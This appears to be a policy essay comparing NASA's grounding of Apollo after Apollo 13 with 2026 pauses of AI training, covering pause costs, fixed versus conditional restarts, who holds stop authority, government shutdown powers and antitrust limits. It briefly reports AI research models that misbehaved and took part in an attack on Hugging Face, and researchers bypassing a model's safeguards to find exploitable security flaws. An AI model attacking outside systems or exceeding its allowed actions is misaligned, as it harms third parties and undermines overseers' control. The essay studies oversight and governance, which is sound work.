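No company has published the cost of a pause. Experts told Forlini in August that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power on the investigation alone. OpenAI said only that its new safeguards had come at "great cost". NASA's $10 million to $15 million for the Apollo changes would be somewhere around $100 million today, but that money paid for hardware for several spacecraft, so the two sums are not directly comparable.

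For an AI company, the larger loss is usually time. Idle chips cost nearly as much as chips in use, so the company has a strong reason to use them for other work. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going while its largest was on hold. Using chips this way makes a pause cheaper but also less of a pause, for the reason Lifland's estimate illustrates.

Investors did not obviously object to Anthropic's delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that the company's newly listed shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but it counts a little against the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

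### Why some pauses take longer

Hardware explains much of the difference in length between Apollo and AI pauses. NASA's contractors had to make new tanks, test them and fit them into a spacecraft that was already built. An AI company can restart on any day, but a Moon mission to a given landing site had suitable launch dates only about once a month. When a hydrogen tank on Apollo 12 leaked two days before launch, technicians had to replace it in time or wait another month.

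An AI pause may need to last much longer than the software fix takes, even though a developer can change its software and network settings in hours. The main fault in the Boeing 737 MAX was in software that pushed the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing at first expected to have a correction ready within weeks. The grounding lasted 20 months because regulators reviewed the system much more widely, found further problems and had to settle what pilots needed to learn.

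Few AI pauses have included an equivalent of that review. OpenAI decided for itself when its changes were good enough, while important questions about the cause were still open. Uncertainty about the cause should lengthen a pause, as it did after the shuttle shed foam a second time. In 2026 it mostly did not, perhaps because OpenAI relied on containing its models, which it could do without knowing exactly why they had misbehaved.

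Rivals create pressure to shorten a pause, but NASA was fortunate to have already won the race to land people on the Moon. During the grounding, the Soviet Union brought back lunar soil with one uncrewed probe and landed a remote-controlled rover with another. George Low, by then NASA's acting administrator, told the Senate committee's chairman that the scientific gains were relatively minor. He worried more that Soviet launches were becoming more frequent and American launches less frequent, yet NASA kept its January date. Paine had even sent the Review Board's full report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences so that cosmonauts would not face the same hazard.

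An AI company racing its competitors has a harder choice. If it expects to lose customers and staff with each week of delay, it will be inclined to treat ambiguous evidence as grounds to restart. This pressure is weakest when every competitor has to stop for the same length of time, which is one advantage of a fixed-length pause.

### A fixed period or a condition

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed such a period for internal use. Before using a new version of a model for anything except safety testing, a company would send an outside auditor a "hash", a short code that identifies the exact weights. It would then have to wait a set number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. The longer figure allows for faults that take time to appear, such as those that emerge in large groups of agents or over long tasks. In an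 emergency, the auditor could release one named version early.

A big advantage of a fixed period is that outsiders can check it. An auditor with the hash and the date does not have to judge whether a model is safe, and managers under pressure cannot argue their way to an earlier date. The essay on Apollo and AI evaluation similarly proposes giving outside testers at least 60 working days with each frontier model.

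But waiting a fixed number of days doesn't show that a company has fixed the fault. It could run superficial tests and restart on schedule with the fault still there. It could also find and correct a simple error and still be forced to wait. Whoever sets the number must choose it before knowing what will go wrong, and the groundings above ranged from 289 to 975 days.

annawang chose not to block training during the wait, partly because of what happens afterwards. If researchers keep improving their methods while training is stopped, the next run may bring a sudden jump in ability, which is harder to prepare for than a series of small steps. That is an argument against long halts to training of any kind, including those that end on a condition. It has less force when the fault is in the training environment itself, as it was at OpenAI in September, since continuing would mean running more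 agents behind a broken barrier.

A restart condition avoids most of the problems of a fixed length. The pause lasts as long as the work does, and staff have a reason to do that work quickly. But somebody has to decide whether the company has met the condition. If that person works for the company and the condition is vague, the pause may end when the company becomes impatient.

NASA set both a date and a condition. Petrone scheduled Apollo 14 for "no earlier than" 31 January, and Paine told the Senate that NASA would not launch on that date or any other until it had done everything necessary to remove the causes of the accident. The date let thousands of people plan their work, and the condition could only delay the launch. The same arrangement seems best for AI. A pause would have a minimum length, long enough for slow faults to appear, and would end only once the required evidence had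 been published.

Anthropic's delay has the first half of this arrangement. It is to last "at least six weeks," and the company has said it would extend it. But in the passage announcing the delay, Amodei named no test that the model's alignment or the security of its weights must pass. When pretraining begins, outsiders will be able to count the weeks but will have little other basis for judging the delay.

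## Who has the authority to stop and restart

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in the summer and autumn of 2026, and when to restart. NASA did the same in 1970, but it was spending public money, and its officials had to defend their decisions to Congress, which voted on its budget.

### Who could stop an Apollo flight

After the accident, Apollo's chain of command started with Thomas Paine, who ran NASA, followed by Dale Myers, who ran manned spaceflight, and Rocco Petrone, who ran the Apollo program.

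Many people below them could also stop a flight. A few weeks before each launch, NASA held a flight readiness review, where its centres and contractors reported on the spacecraft, the rocket and the ground equipment. An unresolved fault could postpone the launch. On launch day, the launch director at Kennedy could halt the countdown without approval from Washington, and after lift-off the flight director in Houston could end the mission early.

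Apollo 14 launched 40 minutes late because the launch team waited for bad weather to pass. The team was following weather rules that NASA had tightened after lightning struck Apollo 12 twice during its launch in November 1969.

A launch needed everyone's agreement, so one person with a good reason could stop it. This protected crews only if the people who could stop a launch knew about the problem. In March 1970, many of the people who could have delayed Apollo 13 had not heard about the long heating of its oxygen tank.

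### Who decided that Apollo 14 could fly

The Apollo 13 Review Board could recommend repairs but could not keep Apollo grounded. In its findings, which the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences reprinted, the board left the modifications and new tests to "the Apollo organization in the months ahead", meaning Myers, Petrone and the centres under them.

Paine wanted more advice before he accepted the Board's recommendations. He had received its report only a day before he appeared before the House Committee on Science and Astronautics on 16 June 1970. He declined to evaluate it until he had further reviews from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and Myers's office, which he expected in about ten days. He told the committee that Apollo 14's new December launch date was also open to review.

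None of these advisers could overrule Paine. But he put the safety panel's letter on the Senate's record two weeks later, and the panel's chairman, Charles Harrington, came to the hearing to answer questions. If Paine had ignored the panel, the senators could have found out from Harrington.

Myers and Petrone proposed the repairs and the schedule while running the Apollo programme, whose staff wanted to fly again, so the programme had a large say in its own restart. Paine left NASA in September 1970, and George Low was acting administrator when Apollo 14 launched. Before he left, Paine had told House and Senate committees what NASA had to do before it flew again, which would have made it awkward for a successor to quietly lower the standard.

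### What Congress could do

Congress could have passed a law to keep Apollo on the ground, but it usually exercised its power through NASA's budget. On 2 September 1970, during the grounding, Paine cancelled two of the remaining Moon missions because of budget cuts. These cuts had a more lasting effect than the accident, which delayed Apollo 14 by a few months.

On safety, the committees mostly let NASA investigate first. George Miller, who chaired the House committee, said it had decided to wait for NASA to finish before calling in the agency's officials. Congress still had some information in the meantime, because one of the Board's observers worked for Miller's committee. Another observer, the Apollo 8 astronaut William Anders, was executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which advised the president.

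NASA both ran its crewed flights and decided whether they could go ahead. No outside regulator had to approve them, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration had to approve the return of the Boeing 737 MAX. NASA answered to Congress, but this did not guarantee good judgement. Congressional oversight was much the same in January 1986, when NASA managers launched *Challenger* after engineers had warned about the cold.

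### Who decides inside an AI company

OpenAI's rule is that staff should stop an activity if they can't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes, which gives them some of a launch director's authority. But a launch director was a senior official whose job included refusing to launch, while an engineer on call at OpenAI may have to stop an expensive run that belongs to a more senior colleague. How well the rule works will depend partly on what happens to the first person who stops a large run over a false alarm.

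Larger decisions go to the executives. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. OpenAI's board can reverse that decision. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these roles may have changed. The group's members work for the person they advise. Edgar Cortright also worked for the person he advised, NASA administrator Thomas Paine, when he led the Apollo 13 Review Board, but Paine published Cortright's findings on the day he received them.

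The strongest internal check on paper is the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general made the committee's authority a condition of not opposing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release. This wording fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led it.

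Staff also have some informal power, because they can leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused in August. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The threat to resign matters when skilled researchers are scarce, but each resignation leaves fewer worried researchers inside the company to object.

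The White House had no formal role in these decisions. OpenAI told it about the August delay to Astra. At the time, the administration was designing a voluntary review of new models, and Axios reported that companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models.

| | Apollo after the accident | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Can stop an activity at once** | Launch director, flight director | Staff who cannot clear a severe alert |
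| **Recommends** | Review Board, safety panel, Myers's office | Safety Advisory Group |
| **Decides on restarting** | NASA's administrator | Executives |
| **Can overrule that decision** | The president, or Congress by law | The board; the Foundation's committee on releases |
| **Can withhold money** | Congress | Investors and customers |

Congress funded Apollo, and in 1970 some of its members wanted to delay Apollo 14 until 1971 to save money. AI companies' investors, by contrast, usually want new models soon.

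### The order that took two models offline

The US government stopped two frontier models in 2026, though not after an incident like those at OpenAI. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The company could not check users' nationality in real time. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The order had lasted 18 days, longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in August.

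The trigger resembled a failed test. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the method let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic considered the flaws minor and said other models had them too.

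The department used export law, informing Anthropic in a private letter that the company now needed a licence. Officials often use such letters to block sales of chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the order's legal basis uncertain. One of the rules cited in the letter applies only to military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it. The rules restrict the "release" of technology, and a customer sees the model's answers but not its weights. The Commerce Department has itself treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

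The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is a real concern. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude software in the form that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make such software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a conversation with a model one.

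The order was quick but a poor example of a grounding. The department did not explain what Anthropic had to fix, and its letter became public only through the press. Just Security urged the department to publish the threat and the steps that would resolve it. In 1970, NASA's crews and contractors knew what had to change before the next flight. The order also dealt with access to finished models, so it offered no obvious way to stop a dangerous training run.

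AI executives called the administration's case-by-case approach more damaging than anything proposed under President Biden, according to a Politico report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. Anthropic, however, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

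### What European and state law allow

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission can also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a large-scale risk. It may hold talks with the developer first. These measures are formally requests, but a company that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

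This power applies to models on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. The Commission could therefore try to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from European customers, but it had no clear power to halt the July tests in which copies of Sol helped attack Hugging Face.

American state laws are weaker still. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide for financial penalties, but neither gives an official the power to order a model offline. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to intervene.

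### The White House Accord and the Kill Switch Act

On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's second training pause, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it encourages companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

The administration later added deadlines. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. An auditor could find that a company had restarted too early, but a voluntary agreement gives nobody the power to stop it again.

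The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would give the secretary of homeland security the power to order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

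A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

The bill's trigger is broader than those in the state reporting laws. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that a "loss-of-control scenario" means a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit this definition, although nobody was injured.

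By early December Congress had not passed the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may help, but the president could still veto the bill.

| | What officials can order | Can it stop training or tests? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
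| **US export controls** | An end to foreigners' access | No clear power | Used in June; legal basis disputed |
| **EU AI Act** | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Not before a model is on the market | In force |
| **California and New York laws** | No shutdown; officials can seek penalties | No | California's in force; New York's starts in January |
| **White House Accord** | Nothing binding | No | Voluntary |
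| **AI Kill Switch Act** | A slowdown or shutdown | Depends on rules not yet written | Not law |

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

NASA could ground Apollo without another American agency flying to the Moon in its place, but an AI company that stops has competitors who may continue. Anthropic gave this as its reason for withdrawing its pause commitment in February 2026. In a passage quoted by Axios, it warned that a developer who stopped alone could leave "a world that is less safe".

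The argument assumes that the developer that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it, and that staying ahead lets it improve the rest of the industry. Amodei calls the second effect a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

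That admission drew criticism. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argued that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it. The organisers cited the February decision.

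David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked Anthropic's chief executive for calling for a slowdown in September. Sacks told him to go ahead and slow down, since the leading companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

Events since February give the critics some support. OpenAI paused in August although Anthropic was insisting that it did not need to, and Anthropic delayed its pretraining in November without waiting for anyone else. Competition evidently does not prevent one company from pausing briefly.

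A long or open-ended pause is harder. A pause as long as Apollo's would use up about four-fifths of the American lead over Chinese models by Amodei's highest estimate, and more than the whole lead by his lowest. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next, well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes the gap to investor pressure and competition between companies. Anthropic's February argument is therefore reasonable against promising to stop for as long as it takes, but weak against promising to pause for a few weeks after a serious failure.

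### Amodei's proposed law

A law that applied to everyone would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can help build better AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development.

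Under the fourth part, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait would apply to every new frontier model even if nothing had gone wrong, so it is more like a compulsory inspection period than a grounding. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. That authority is closer to a grounding and, unlike the EU's, could be used on a model before anyone sold it.

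Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the new rules. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points. Liability matters for restarts because a company could not defend a reckless restart merely by showing that it had waited the required number of days.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. He argued that large companies with one family of models can afford to comply but start-ups cannot, and that the rules make no sense for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply from safety advocates that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them.

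A law on frontier models need not cover small ones, and California and New York already reserve most of their requirements for large developers. A waiting period would also hurt the companies with the newest models most, so it would be an odd way for Anthropic to protect its lead. Sacks's point is stronger for start-ups that want to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for audits and evaluators before they had the income of an established company.

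Politicians were slow to act. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's September warnings ran into "political intransigence in Washington". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said companies were responsible for making AI safe. VandeHei and Allen found that the law had not changed eleven weeks after the first essay.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

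Without a law, companies could try to agree on a pause among themselves, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between rivals to produce less is one of the clearest examples. A safety motive may not make such a deal legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

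On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

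The companies have a good defense if the plaintiffs can show only public support. Rivals may lawfully do the same thing at the same time if each decides independently, and they may jointly ask the government for a law. A company that stops its own faulty tests after a break-in has made no agreement with anyone. The legal risk would be much greater if executives privately agreed on how long they would all pause, or promised each other not to release models before a certain date.

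Congress could reduce that risk by passing an exemption. Saunders pointed out in September that Congress already had a bill of the kind the companies wanted, though House leaders had scheduled a vote on electricity costs instead. Regulators could also publish guidance on what companies may discuss. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A law that made every company wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than coordinating with each other.

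### Whether a pause helps rivals and attackers

Johnson opposed a moratorium partly because of China, and Amodei shares some of his concern. Amodei opposes a general halt partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. But he argues that the United States can also slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips, and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

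Whether a precaution would use up too much of the lead depends on its length. Gould and Bostock forecast that waiting 60 days before using each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days. That is roughly a third to two-thirds of Amodei's estimate of the lead, if Chinese companies did not slow down at all. A single two-week pause after an incident would use up far less. Amodei also wants American officials to work with China on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline through which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other.

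When one company pauses, criminals will keep using AI, and defenders may lose their best tools in the meantime. The June order cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including people protecting computer systems. But most of the pauses in 2026 left existing products running, so defenders kept the models they had. A new model may also help attackers once they find a way around its safeguards.

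A company can use a pause to strengthen its own defences. Amodei said that delaying pretraining let Anthropic move more people to security work and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number means little without knowing how serious the problems were, but attackers are directly worse off when model weights are harder to steal.

Holding a model back can also give defenders a head start. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. Experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency group to review it. They could start before customers had access to the models that found it. The length of their head start depends on how soon another developer builds a model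 that can find the same attack.
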